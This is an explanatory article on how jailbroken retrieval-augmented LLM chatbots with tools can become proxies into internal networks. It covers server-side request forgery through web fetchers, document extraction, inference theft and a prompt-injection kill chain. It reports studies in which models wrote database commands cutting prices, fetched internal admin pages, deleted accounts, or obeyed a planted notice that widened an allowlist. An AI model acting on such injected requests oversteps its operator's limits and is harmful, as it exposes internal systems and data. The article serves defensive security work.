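# How a jailbroken retrieval-augmented LLM application can become a proxy into internal networks and external services

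## What is a retrieval-augmented LLM application, and what can it reach?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text as input and writes text as output. Its knowledge comes from its training data, which doesn't include a particular company's return policy, yesterday's stock levels or a given customer's order. A retrieval-augmented application supplies such information by looking up documents relevant to a user's message and giving them to an LLM along with the message. This technique is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and many customer-service chatbots, company search tools and personal assistants use it.

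Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For each question, their program found the few closest passages and added them to the model's input alongside the question. They trained the searching and writing parts together, but most applications today skip this joint training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a field in which the language model stays frozen and only the documents change.

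A retrieval-augmented LLM application needs connections to a document store, usually to some databases, often to the web, and to a paid account with the model provider. The user has none of these connections. If the user can steer how the application uses them, the application becomes a proxy, meaning a program that passes on traffic for someone else, so that the traffic arrives from the proxy's address instead of the sender's.

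### One message, from the chat box to the answer

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) discusses a support chatbot for a furniture retailer, and we use a slightly extended version as a running example. The chatbot answers general questions, such as "what's your return policy?", from retrieved documents. It uses tools, which are functions in the shop's own software, to look up prices, handle returns and cancel orders. Suppose the shop also lets it fetch web pages so that it can read a manufacturer's assembly instructions, and that the program runs on a rented cloud machine under a service account, an identity that the cloud company issues to a program instead of a person. The shop is the operator, meaning it runs the application and pays for use of the model, which runs elsewhere at a model provider.

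A customer writes that a leg has split on an oak table bought in October, and asks whether the shop will still take it back.

Part of the work happened long before this message arrived. The shop's software cut its policy documents into chunks and ran each chunk through an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers (a vector) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It stored the vectors in a database. Now the software embeds the customer's message in the same way and compares the result with every stored vector, or with a well-chosen subset. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

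sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the message has the vector (0.8, 0.6), the returns policy has (0.6, 0.8) and the parking directions have (−0.6, 0.8). The policy then scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the parking directions score −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The software keeps the *k* best-scoring chunks, where *k* is a small number the designer picked.

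Next the application assembles the prompt. It starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model ("you are a support assistant for a furniture shop, discuss only furniture"), then adds the retrieved chunks and the customer's message. The order varies. In the medical test chatbot from *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024), the template puts the model's role first, followed by the question, the retrieved records and a cue to answer. In either order, the model receives one run of text. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, traces many of the security flaws in LLM applications to this arrangement, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

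The returns policy gives the model a rule, such as sixty days from delivery, but not the delivery date. To look up the date, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request containing the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. OpenAI's manual, *Function calling*, and Anthropic's, *How tool use works*, describe nearly the same tool-calling loop.

1. The application sends the model the conversation and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes.
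2. The model replies with a tool call, here a request to look up an order by its number.
3. The application's code reads the call and runs the matching function. The function connects to the order database, logs in with the shop's password and gets the record.
4. The code adds the record to the conversation and sends all of it back to the model.
5. The model writes an answer for the customer or another tool call, in which case the loop goes round again.

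Anthropic states, "The model never runs anything on its own." It receives the operator's description of a tool and the result the tool's code returns, but never the code itself. The model therefore does not need the database password and, in a sensibly built application, never sees it. The shop's code opens the database connection from the shop's machine, using the shop's credentials. Security designs such as *ToolFence* (2026), which authorises tool calls one by one, use this boundary. *ToolFence* does not assume that the model can resist manipulation, and it puts a trusted controller between the calls the model proposes and the software that carries them out.

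The exception is tools that providers run themselves. When an operator switches on Anthropic's web search or web fetch tool, Anthropic's servers do the fetching before the reply comes back. If the furniture shop in the running example used these tools, page requests would start from Anthropic's infrastructure, so the website should not see the shop's address, and the tools should not be able to reach machines that answer only inside the shop's private network. The shop instead wrote its own fetcher, which runs on its own cloud machine, although the two setups can look identical in the chat window.

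How much a tool exposes also depends on whether the model or the code fills in its arguments. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model supply a value that the code already has. For example, if the customer has already picked an order from a menu, the code should pass the order number to the refund function, and the model should not supply it. OpenAI presents this as a way to shift work from the model to code, but it also helps security, because a chat message can't change a value that never passes through the model. A web fetcher is at the other extreme, because its purpose is to accept an address that nobody at the shop chose in advance.

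In the sequence so far, the document search ran once, automatically, before the model saw anything, but this design is becoming less common. Tang and colleagues distinguish pipelines, where the designer fixes the order of steps, from agents, where the model's output determines at run time whether to retrieve, what to look for and how many times. The results of *AgenticRAG* (2026), a system for searching company knowledge bases, show the reason for the shift. On recall at one, a measure of how much of the relevant material the top-ranked result captures, a single search averaged 8.4%. When the model drove the search through tool calls, the figure rose to 43.5% with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 49.6% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The full system made just under five tool calls on average. Because of gains like these, retrieval is becoming one more tool for the model to call, and an operator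 who only wanted good document search may end up running a tool loop.

### What the assistant can reach and a customer cannot

Put the customer's laptop and the shop's assistant side by side, and the assistant has four things that the laptop lacks.

- **Internal hosts.** The order database, the stock system and perhaps a few staff-only admin pages answer only to machines inside the shop's private network. A customer's browser gets nothing from them. The assistant's program runs inside that network, because it could not look up orders otherwise.
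- **Stored credentials.** The program holds a login for the order database and a key for the model provider. Through its service account it can also read the document store and whatever else the shop's engineers have let that account read. Many cloud machines have a metadata service as well, an internal address that hands out the machine's configuration and temporary credentials to programs running on it.
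- **The outside internet, from the shop's address.** The customer can already visit any public website. What the assistant adds is the origin: a site that it visits records a request from the furniture shop.
- **A paid model account.** Every message costs the shop money, and the charge covers more than the customer's own words. The model also has to read the system prompt, the retrieved chunks and the earlier conversation, and OpenAI bills tool descriptions as input too, whether or not the model uses the tools.

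This list is an upper bound, because the assistant's machine may be able to contact the stock system even if none of the assistant's tools ever do. An order lookup that runs one fixed query against one database gives a chat user access to very little of the private network, however much the machine itself can reach. The fetcher is the worrying part because it combines a wide choice of destinations with text that a stranger can influence. How wide that choice is depends on checks in the fetcher's code and on the network's egress controls, which limit the destinations a program may contact.

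### The hostile user

The attacker here is a hostile user with ordinary access to only the application's input box or the web endpoint behind it. NIST calls this "query access". They can send messages, read the replies and try again, perhaps thousands of times with a script. They have no password for the shop's systems and no foothold in its network, and they cannot edit the system prompt, the application's code or the model. At first they probably don't know which tools exist.

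Much of the research on attacks against LLM agents assumes that the attacker is someone other than the user. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), a test suite for agent security, the user's request is benign and the attacker controls the documents and tool outputs that the agent reads. *ToolFence* likewise treats the user's request as authentic. This assumption suits an email assistant, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also examine, because the assistant has exactly the access its user has, so the user would gain nothing by attacking it. The furniture shop's assistant, however, has authority that the customer lacks, and the customer is a stranger. A defence that permits actions based on what the user wants provides little protection when the user is the attacker.

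Two terms, both used loosely in the field, describe how such a person gets the model to misbehave. A jailbreak is input that makes a model do something it has been trained to refuse or that its system prompt forbids. Prompt injection means placing an attacker's instructions in the model's input. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions as the user, and indirect when they are in a document or web page that the application reads. A single message can be both a jailbreak and an injection. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy wrongly filed jailbreaking under prompt injection. The 2025 edition covers both under a broader heading, "direct prompting attack", though it still refers in places to injecting a jailbreak. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues drop the distinction between direct and indirect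 injection.

That distinction is less clear for the furniture shop. Indirect injection normally requires what NIST calls "resource control", the ability to alter something the application will read. If an assistant fetches web pages, a customer can gain this control by publishing a page that contains instructions and asking the assistant to read it.

A jailbreak changes the text the model writes, but it does not give the application access to any system it could not already reach. Harm to the network begins when the application's code acts on that text with authority the user lacks. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, or server-side request forgery when the code sends a network request to a destination the attacker chose.

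A hostile user of the shop's assistant may want one or more of the following.

The most serious is access to the shop's internal systems. The attacker uses the assistant as a pivot, a machine they can reach and use to contact others they cannot reach directly. For example, they could get the fetcher to return a staff-only stock page.

An attacker can also exploit the shop's network address. Someone who wants to probe or pester a third party might prefer that party's logs to show a furniture retailer. This is called origin masking. It requires no access to anything private, but it does require a tool that sends requests to destinations the user chooses. A page fetcher is a poor substitute for a real proxy because it typically handles one page at a time, and the reply passes through a language model that may shorten or garble it.

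The last is the model itself. The shop pays for every answer, so a user who gets the assistant to write software or translate novels is spending the shop's money. Inference theft is using or reselling model output without permission from whoever pays for it. Unlike the other two, it doesn't require a tool.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also treat the chatbot's own users as the main source of danger, but they worry about different harms. An attacker could trick a customer into pasting in a malicious prompt that leaks the customer's data, or users could share screenshots of the bot saying something embarrassing. They note that a poor implementation might let one customer see another's order, which they would prevent by asking for credentials or by locking each session to one customer's data. Their chatbot has no general web fetcher, which largely explains why they don't include network access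 among the risks.

### Retrieval without tools

Without the order lookup and the fetcher, the assistant is a plain retrieval application that embeds the message, searches the database, assembles the prompt and prints the model's answer. It still opens network connections. In the centralised design that *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) calls the most common for large services, the software encodes the query, matches it against an index and sends the best passages to a cloud-hosted model. But the operator fixed each of those destinations when it built the application. A customer's message can change which chunks the database returns and what the model writes about them, but not where any connection goes. Even if a thoroughly jailbroken model writes out the address of the stock system, the application only prints it as text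 in the chat window.

A hostile user can extract documents from such an application, possibly nearly all of them. Cohen and colleagues tested this on a medical chatbot that had search but no tools. Their attack combined a jailbreak, which made the model repeat the retrieved records, with extra text tuned so that each new message would retrieve records from a different part of the database. They recovered between 80% and 99.8% of the stored data, depending on the setup. The chatbot was their own laboratory system, and they assumed that the attacker could run its embedding model and knew which one it was, which a real attacker would have to find out or guess. Even so, the result is a good reason to keep anything the public isn't allowed to read out of a public chatbot's document store. NIST adds that asking for the retrieved text is sometimes enough to get it back verbatim.

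The hostile user can also use the model itself at the shop's expense. So a plain retrieval application can leak documents and allow inference theft, but the user can't pivot through it to other systems or use it to hide where their traffic comes from.

*Securing RAG*, a survey by Ammann, Ott and colleagues (2025), lists eleven risks, most of which involve documents being leaked or tampered with. It discusses the model's power to act only under indirect prompt injection, which it describes as particularly critical when the model can trigger API calls (requests to other software) or interact with external systems.

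It can be hard to tell whether an application has tools. NIST warns about programs that use a model's output to build a command and then run it with no human check, which is effectively a tool call. Some chat windows display images from any web address that appears in the model's answer. The reader's browser makes that request, not the shop's server, so it can leak a conversation but gives no route into the shop's network. But if a support bot previews links and the shop's server fetches the pages, the bot has a web fetcher, and the customer chooses the address.

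## What does a jailbreak give the user, and is one needed?

A hostile user of the furniture shop's assistant may run into three barriers. The model's safety training makes it refuse some requests, the system prompt limits it to the shop's business, and the application's code restricts what a tool call can do. A jailbreak can remove the first two but has no effect on the code. Some attacks don't need a jailbreak because they contain nothing the model would refuse.

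### Three barriers

The model provider builds the first barrier when it trains the model to refuse requests it considers harmful, such as requests for working malware. The shop has no part in that training, and every other application that uses the same model starts with the same refusals.

The second barrier is the shop's instruction, written in the system prompt, to discuss only furniture. Translating a novel is harmless, so safety training gives the model no reason to refuse, and the shop's instruction is the only barrier to that request. The model receives this instruction as text, in the same input as the customer's message.

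The third barrier is ordinary software. The order lookup might take the customer's identity from the login session and return only that customer's orders. The assistant's database account might have permission to read prices but not change them. The fetcher might accept only the addresses of a dozen furniture manufacturers. These checks run after the model has written its tool call, and nothing in the conversation can change their outcome.

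Suppose a customer jailbreaks the assistant completely, so that it fulfils harmful and off-topic requests, and then asks to see a neighbour's order. The model writes a tool call containing the neighbour's order number, but the lookup code returns an error because the order doesn't match the customer's login. Rephrasing the request doesn't help, because the lookup code uses only the order number and the login, not the conversation.

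Another shop might put the same rule in its system prompt ("only look up orders for the customer you are talking to") but let the lookup function return any order whose number it receives. The policy is the same as the first shop's, but here a jailbreak defeats it. An operator can tell which kind of rule it has by asking what would happen if the model wrote the most harmful tool call it could.

A second language model that checks the first one's work doesn't count as the third barrier either, because it also reads text that an attacker may have written. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cryptocurrency companies that use a model to audit their staff's actions. A dishonest employee could word an action so that the auditor passes it. To measure this weakness more generally, the researchers wrote 2,790 pairs of test inputs, each with a plain version and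 a version with misleading text added. The misleading text reduced the performance of six open models by 24% to 36%.

### Two laboratory attacks from 2024

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*, built and attacked a shop chatbot that relied almost entirely on the first two barriers. One tool turned a customer's request into a database command, a second ran the command and a third tidied up the answer. The model's instructions described two database tables, one of products and prices and one of customer accounts. A request for a watch under $200, for example, became a search of the products table.

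The attacker in this experiment knew nothing about the tools or the tables and could only type into the chat. The attack message began with a jailbreak. The rest was general enough to send to almost any application. It asked the model to work out where it was running and what was valuable there, then choose and carry out an action that would benefit the user at the system's expense. The model chose to cut every price in the shop by 10% and wrote a command to do it. The application's next step was to send that command to the database.

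Cohen and colleagues anticipate the objection that a real database would reject the command, because a careful operator doesn't let a chatbot change prices. They reply that they set out to show that a jailbroken model would produce the command, and that the database's security is a separate issue. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but for an operator, the database's permissions decide whether the attack does any harm. A chatbot that only looks up prices can use a read-only account, and the database will then reject the command with an error message.

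The transcript also shows that a jailbreak can get the model to answer without making the answer accurate. When asked what sensitive information was within reach, the model invented much of its response. It listed card numbers, bank details, browsing histories and medical records, but the tables described to it contained only names, addresses, phone numbers and account balances.

The same paper describes an attack that wastes the operator's money and stops the application from serving its user. An email assistant checked each draft reply for unsafe content and rewrote any draft that failed. The researchers sent it an email that made every rewrite fail too, so the assistant kept checking and rewriting without finishing, with more paid calls to the model each round. They recommend a limit on the number of calls, which is another check in ordinary code.

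Their other 2024 attack extracted most of a medical chatbot's document store. Earlier attacks on such stores could confirm that a particular document was there, or extract single items such as phone numbers. Cohen and colleagues explain that the jailbreak let them extract whole documents without knowing in advance what the store contained. The chatbot had no code to control which users could see which records. Once the search had placed a record in the model's input, only the model's refusals could keep it from the user.

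The researchers did not attack a live service in either study. The price-cutting attack is a single demonstration with no reported success rate, so it doesn't show how often such a message would work.

### Jailbreaking as privilege escalation

Nassi is also an author of a broader account of these attacks. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection has grown from a trick for changing a chatbot's answers into a way of delivering malware, which they call promptware. They borrow the idea of a kill chain, a list of the stages an attack passes through, from conventional computer security. Theirs has seven stages:

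1. Initial access: the attacker's instructions enter the model's input. This is the prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to follow instructions it would otherwise refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected text makes the model describe the data and tools around it.
4. Persistence: the instructions remain in a document store or in the application's memory and take effect again later.
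5. Command and control: the application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals the data, moves the money or does whatever else they came to do.

An attack can skip stages or combine them.

Brodt and colleagues use "privilege" to mean a language model's willingness to do things that it can do but that its training or system prompt forbids. They acknowledge that nothing happens inside the model like privilege escalation in conventional security, where a user gains permissions from the operating system, for example by becoming an administrator.

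Comparing a jailbreak to privilege escalation makes sense from the customer's point of view. A customer who could only ask about furniture before the jailbreak can now steer a program that has a database login and runs inside the shop's network. But the program's own permissions haven't changed, so an operator who reads "privilege escalation" in the conventional sense will overestimate what a jailbreak does. According to the paper, the application's capabilities limit how much harm an attack can do.

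The paper also lists 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 to show how common long attacks have become, but its totals for attacks with four or more stages disagree. The abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15. A row-by-row count of the list gives 22 (13 with four stages and nine with five), which matches the paper's summary table. Fifteen is the count for 2025 and 2026 alone, and the other seven attacks are from 2024. The figure of 21 may come from a passage that counts two five-stage attacks in 2024, where the list has three.

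Only one of the 22 attacks starts with the attacker typing into the application. Its target was the 2024 shop chatbot, a laboratory system, although the introduction describes the long attacks as being against production systems. The others start with an email, a web page, a calendar invitation or other material that reaches someone else's assistant. Persistence and command and control are useful to an attacker who has no other way to talk to the application. The furniture shop's customer has less need of them because they can send another message in the chat window.

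The number of stages in an attack also doesn't reliably indicate how much damage it does. In November 2024, someone used social engineering through direct messages to get Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to pay out about $47,000. By the paper's count, that attack had only three stages. Persuading the model was enough because the agent had the authority to transfer the money.

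### Requests that need no jailbreak

The second stage, privilege escalation, is optional. Brodt and colleagues note that initial access may be enough if the injected instructions "request actions the model would perform under benign conditions". Three of the 36 cases in their list have no privilege escalation. Several others list something such as a tool that ran automatically or an approval step that the attacker got around, rather than a jailbreak in the usual sense.

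The furniture shop, for example, built its web fetcher so that a customer can give the assistant an address and ask it to read the assembly instructions there. A request for a staff-only stock page looks much the same, and the model may have nothing to indicate that the page is on a private machine. Neither its safety training nor an instruction to discuss only furniture gives it a clear reason to refuse. The fetcher's code and the network's rules then determine whether the page comes back.

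Someone who wants free use of the model may not need a jailbreak either. Writing software or translating a novel breaks no rule of the provider's, so at most the user has to get past the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues studied how often that prompt holds. They point out that the developer of a traditional program builds each of its functions, whereas the developer of an LLM application starts with a model that can do almost anything and tries to restrict it. They define an application's intended limits with a probability:

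P(a, t | C)

Given the developer's constraints *C*, the model has some probability of completing task *t* when it receives input *a*. That probability should be above zero for tasks the application is meant to do and, whatever the input, close to zero for all others. A "capability upgrade" happens when some input gets the application to do another application's job. A "capability jailbreak" also defeats the model's safety training, so the user can get any task done, including a malicious one. In the terms used here, an upgrade breaks only the second barrier, and a capability jailbreak breaks the first two.

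The researchers tested 199 popular applications from OpenAI's GPT Store, Coze, AgentBuilder and Poe. They sorted the applications into 20 categories, such as education, news and image editing, and gave each one tasks from categories other than its own. Some tasks were sample questions that other applications suggest to their users, and GPT-4o wrote others to fall outside a given application's purpose. The researchers also used a separate set of malicious tasks, some of which they reworded with known jailbreak techniques. A language model judged whether each application had completed its task, and human checkers agreed with it in 283 of 300 sampled cases.

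Of the 199 applications, 178 (89%) either completed tasks from more than 15 categories or carried out malicious tasks. That figure combines two outcomes, and some of the malicious tasks used jailbreaks, so it isn't a rate of misuse without a jailbreak. Two narrower results are more useful. All 50 applications from the GPT Store completed tasks from more than ten categories, and 17 of the 199 (about 9%) carried out malicious tasks that the researchers had not reworded.

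These are mostly small applications that people build on a platform, often from little more than a description, and many of their developers never tried to restrict them. Zhang and colleagues also examined 11,176 published system prompts and found that 43% set no limits on what the application should do. A user doesn't need a jailbreak to get such an application to write code. The study is therefore better evidence that developers often leave out the second barrier than that strict system prompts fail. In the researchers' controlled experiments, adding clear limits to the prompt considerably reduced the risk of misuse.

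Larger companies have made the same mistake. In early 2025 the Chinese social network Rednote quickly added a translation feature for Americans arriving from TikTok, and users found they could get it to do other tasks. Zhang and colleagues call this the first real case of people exploiting an LLM application through a social media app.

### Retrieval can weaken safety training

The first barrier may also be weaker in a retrieval-augmented application than in the model on its own, even though the model is supposed to answer from documents the operator chose. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested this with 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models. Each model answered the questions first from its own knowledge and then with five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. This part of the study used no jailbreaks. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was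 unsafe.

Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently when given documents, and unsafe answers rose sharply. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Wikipedia does contain some dangerous information, but that explains only a small part of the rise. Just 5.3% of the retrieved sets of paragraphs included anything that two judge models both classed as unsafe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with safe paragraphs and 31.5% of the time with unsafe ones. Weighting these rates by how often each kind of set came up gives the overall figure:

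0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

The safe paragraphs account for about 7.5 of those 9.2 percentage points.

The researchers read a sample of these answers and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, as when it turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on escaping pursuit. Sometimes it added dangerous details from its training, although its instructions were to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training mostly covers direct questions, and that a request to summarise documents is different enough that the model doesn't refuse it. They didn't test this explanation. They found that a single retrieved paragraph was enough to change a model's behaviour, and that more paragraphs tended to make it worse.

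The effect varied a lot between models. With safe paragraphs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0.3% to only 0.7%, while GPT-4o rose from 3.6% to 11.4%. Google's Gemma-7B seemed to resist the effect because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs it was given. All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

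In a second experiment, retrieval made an attacker's work harder. An and colleagues used two automated methods to find text that, when added to a harmful question, gets a particular model to answer it. Both methods need full access to the model's internals, which the furniture shop's customer wouldn't have. The resulting jailbreaks usually worked on Llama-3-8B without retrieval, but most failed once the application added documents to the input. Tuning the text with documents already in the input helped, but the added text also changed which documents the application retrieved, so the model often received different documents from those used in the tuning.

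These jailbreaks were fitted to one exact input, so it isn't surprising that they broke when the input changed. The method that produced readable sentences did slightly better than the one that produced gibberish. Jailbreaks that people write in plain language might therefore survive retrieval better still, but the study didn't include any.

### How well a jailbroken model works

A user who wants the shop's model for free also cares about the quality of its work. A jailbreak can make a model worse at the task itself, an effect that researchers call the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it at Anthropic, using 28 jailbreaks, five of the company's models and five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly on biology. The questions were harmless, so the models could also answer them without a jailbreak. For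 each jailbreak the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They defined the loss as

loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

On one set of difficult graduate-level questions, the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a relative loss of 39.5%. Its average loss across all five sets was 33.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model, lost only 7.7% on average with maximum reasoning. Most of that loss came from a set of questions about DNA cloning, and its average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5%. The strongest jailbreak in the study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

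Many of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request to get it past the provider's filters, and the model has to undo the disguise before it can answer. Weaker models often failed at that step. A request to translate a novel needs no disguise, so the user could send a much simpler message and the loss would probably be smaller. Longer jailbreaks also tended to cause larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the amount of text added and the loss. The median jailbreak added about 4,700 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge, and the furniture shop would pay for those as well.

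Losses were much larger when the model had to use tools. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. It worked as an agent, calling tools and delegating to other agents. Nine of the jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. Five of them also required the agent to keep its work disguised from step to step, which it managed only part of the time, but the other four caused substantial losses too.

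That would hinder an attacker who wants to steer the shop's assistant through a long series of tool calls. It protects much less against one who only wants the fetcher to open a single internal page, which takes one tool call and perhaps no jailbreak.

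## How can a chat message reach an internal system?

A customer can't open the furniture shop's staff-only stock page, but the assistant's web fetcher may be able to, and the customer can influence which address it opens. This is a confused deputy problem, a term from 1988.

### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics about its own use, so the staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging output there. The operating system checked the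 compiler's permissions, which covered that directory, and let it overwrite the bills.

The customer had no right to write to the billing file, and the compiler had that right only so that it could save its statistics. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to tell the operating system which one it was using for a particular file.

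Hardy rejects having the compiler check the file name. Customers sometimes had good reason to name a file in another directory, the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one, and someone might have had to revise the check whenever new files appeared. Tymshare instead added a way for a program to choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's own solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file couldn't provide one for it.

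Anyone can type a web address without having any right to what is there, as with the file name in Hardy's story. When a customer gives the shop's fetcher an address, the fetcher opens it with the shop's network access.

### Server-side request forgery

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses. One entry, MITRE's *CWE-441*, covers confused deputies that forward messages. Forwarding is often a program's proper job, so the entry gives three conditions that together make it a vulnerability:

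- The program has different access from whoever sends it the request.
- The attacker can't contact the target directly.
- The attacker can get the program to forward something it wasn't meant to forward, such as a request to an unexpected machine.

The shop's assistant meets all three if its fetcher will open the stock page.

MITRE's weakness catalogue classifies server-side request forgery (SSRF), which involves a server's own requests, as a form of the confused deputy. Its entry, *CWE-918*, defines SSRF as a web server receiving an address and retrieving the contents without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes to the expected destination. SSRF is older than LLM chatbots. *Uses and Abuses of Server-Side Requests* (Pellegrino, Catakoglu et al., 2016) describes how quickly developers let web applications fetch images and whole pages from user-supplied addresses, before anyone fully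 understood the security consequences.

### From the chat window to the stock system

Suppose the stock system is at `stock.shop.internal`, and the customer asks the assistant to read the page at that address. The customer has to know or guess the address, but internal names are often predictable. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) also assumes, in its experiments on a concert-ticket chatbot, that the attacker knows or can guess the address.

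The request then passes through seven steps, and a check at any of them could stop the attack.

1. **The application receives the message and adds it to the prompt.** A filter could reject messages that contain internal addresses. It would miss an address that reached the model some other way, such as through a web page.
2. **The model writes a tool call** with the name of the fetcher and the address. The system prompt could list the permitted websites and tell the model to refuse all others.
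3. **The application's code reads the tool call.** It could compare the address with a list of furniture manufacturers. The check has to cover redirects, where a permitted site sends the fetcher on to another address, and the machine that a name actually points to. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only an identifier, from which the code builds the address. In the shop, the model would supply a product number and the code would look up the manufacturer's page.
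4. **The shop's server opens a connection to the stock system.** Egress control could block it, since a program that reads manufacturers' websites has no need to contact the stock system.
5. **The stock system receives a request from the assistant's machine.** It could demand a login. MITRE also recommends that a program forwarding a request pass on the identity of whoever started it, so that the target can refuse a request that began with an anonymous customer.
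6. **The code adds the returned page to the conversation.** It could discard anything that came from an internal machine, and then the model would have nothing to repeat.
7. **The model writes a reply, and the application displays it.** A filter could look for stock data in the reply. By this point the stock system has already handled the request, so the filter can protect the data but can't undo any change the request made.

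The checks in the code, the network and the stock system work regardless of what the model writes. Filters on the message and the reply have to recognise unwanted content in free text, and the customer can keep rewording the request until one of them misses it.

Some applications ask the user to approve each fetch. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that a coding assistant would request a cloud machine's metadata address once its user approved the fetch. That user was a victim misled by a document, whereas at the furniture shop the attacker would be the one approving the fetch.

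### Whether the model writes the call

The experiment by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian mostly tests the second step, because they deliberately left out the later checks. Their chatbot, TicketOracle, has one tool, which takes a web address, requests the page and returns the text, truncated to a fixed length. An administrative service on the same machine holds user records and can delete accounts. It accepts requests only from programs on that machine, including the chatbot.

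In April 2026, the researchers tried four direct attacks ten times each on seven models. Every message contained the full internal address. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, carried out all 40 requests, and two other open models, Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1, carried out nearly all of theirs. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 carried out none. Gemini 3 Pro Preview fetched the user records in seven of ten attempts and deleted an account in all ten, but never completed the other two attacks.

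The ten attempts took place in a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, so a score of ten out of ten is weaker evidence than ten successes in separate conversations. The published example also claims special authority for the user, which may have made a cautious model more suspicious than a plain request to read a page would. The researchers didn't try to optimise their wording. A score of zero therefore shows only that these messages failed, and the model might still comply with a different request for an internal page.

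A stricter system prompt, which listed permitted addresses and told the model to refuse others, stopped all the direct attacks on all seven models. The list was text in the prompt, so the model still had to apply it, although Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the list catches forbidden addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them. When the researchers planted a false notice in a concert review, saying that the list now included the administrative service, Llama fetched the user records in all ten attempts. With the weaker system prompt, the attack had succeeded in six of ten. The researchers conclude that the stricter prompt made the attack on Llama more successful, but they had also added the notice to the review, which could account for the difference.

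### Requests with no visible answer

In the stock page example, the customer can read the result. In blind SSRF, the server sends the request but the attacker doesn't see the response. The attacker can't use this to read a stock list, but the request may still change something on the machine that receives it.

TicketOracle included both kinds. In one attack, the administrative service deleted an account and returned a confirmation, which the chatbot passed on. In the blind version, the service returned an empty response, so the researchers checked its log to see whether the request had arrived. Across all seven models, the attack with a confirmation succeeded in 50 of 70 attempts and the blind one in 24. The researchers don't explain the gap. A blind attack only had to reach the service, whereas the others also required the chatbot to repeat the result, so stricter scoring wasn't the cause.

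Both deletions relied on a poor design choice in the administrative service, which allowed deletion through a GET request, the kind a browser uses to open a page. TicketOracle's tool can send only GET requests, which by convention only read information. If the shop's stock system follows that convention, a page fetcher can read from it but can't change the stock.

Some attacks reveal information about an internal network without returning a page. An error message or a long delay can indicate whether anything is running at an address. TicketOracle's fourth attack used the chatbot's replies to find out whether a service was listening on a particular port, one of the numbered channels through which a machine accepts connections. An attacker can map a private network by repeating this for many addresses and ports.

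### Why the stock system answers

Many internal services don't check who is calling them, because their designers expect the network to keep outsiders out. Some of the software used to build retrieval systems works this way. According to Qdrant's *Security & Access Control*, a self-hosted copy of Qdrant, a database for the vectors that represent documents, "accepts requests from anyone who can reach it" unless the operator turns on authentication. Vespa, a search engine, also leaves its internal protocols unauthenticated by default. According to its manual, operators should accept connections only from a controlled set of trusted machines.

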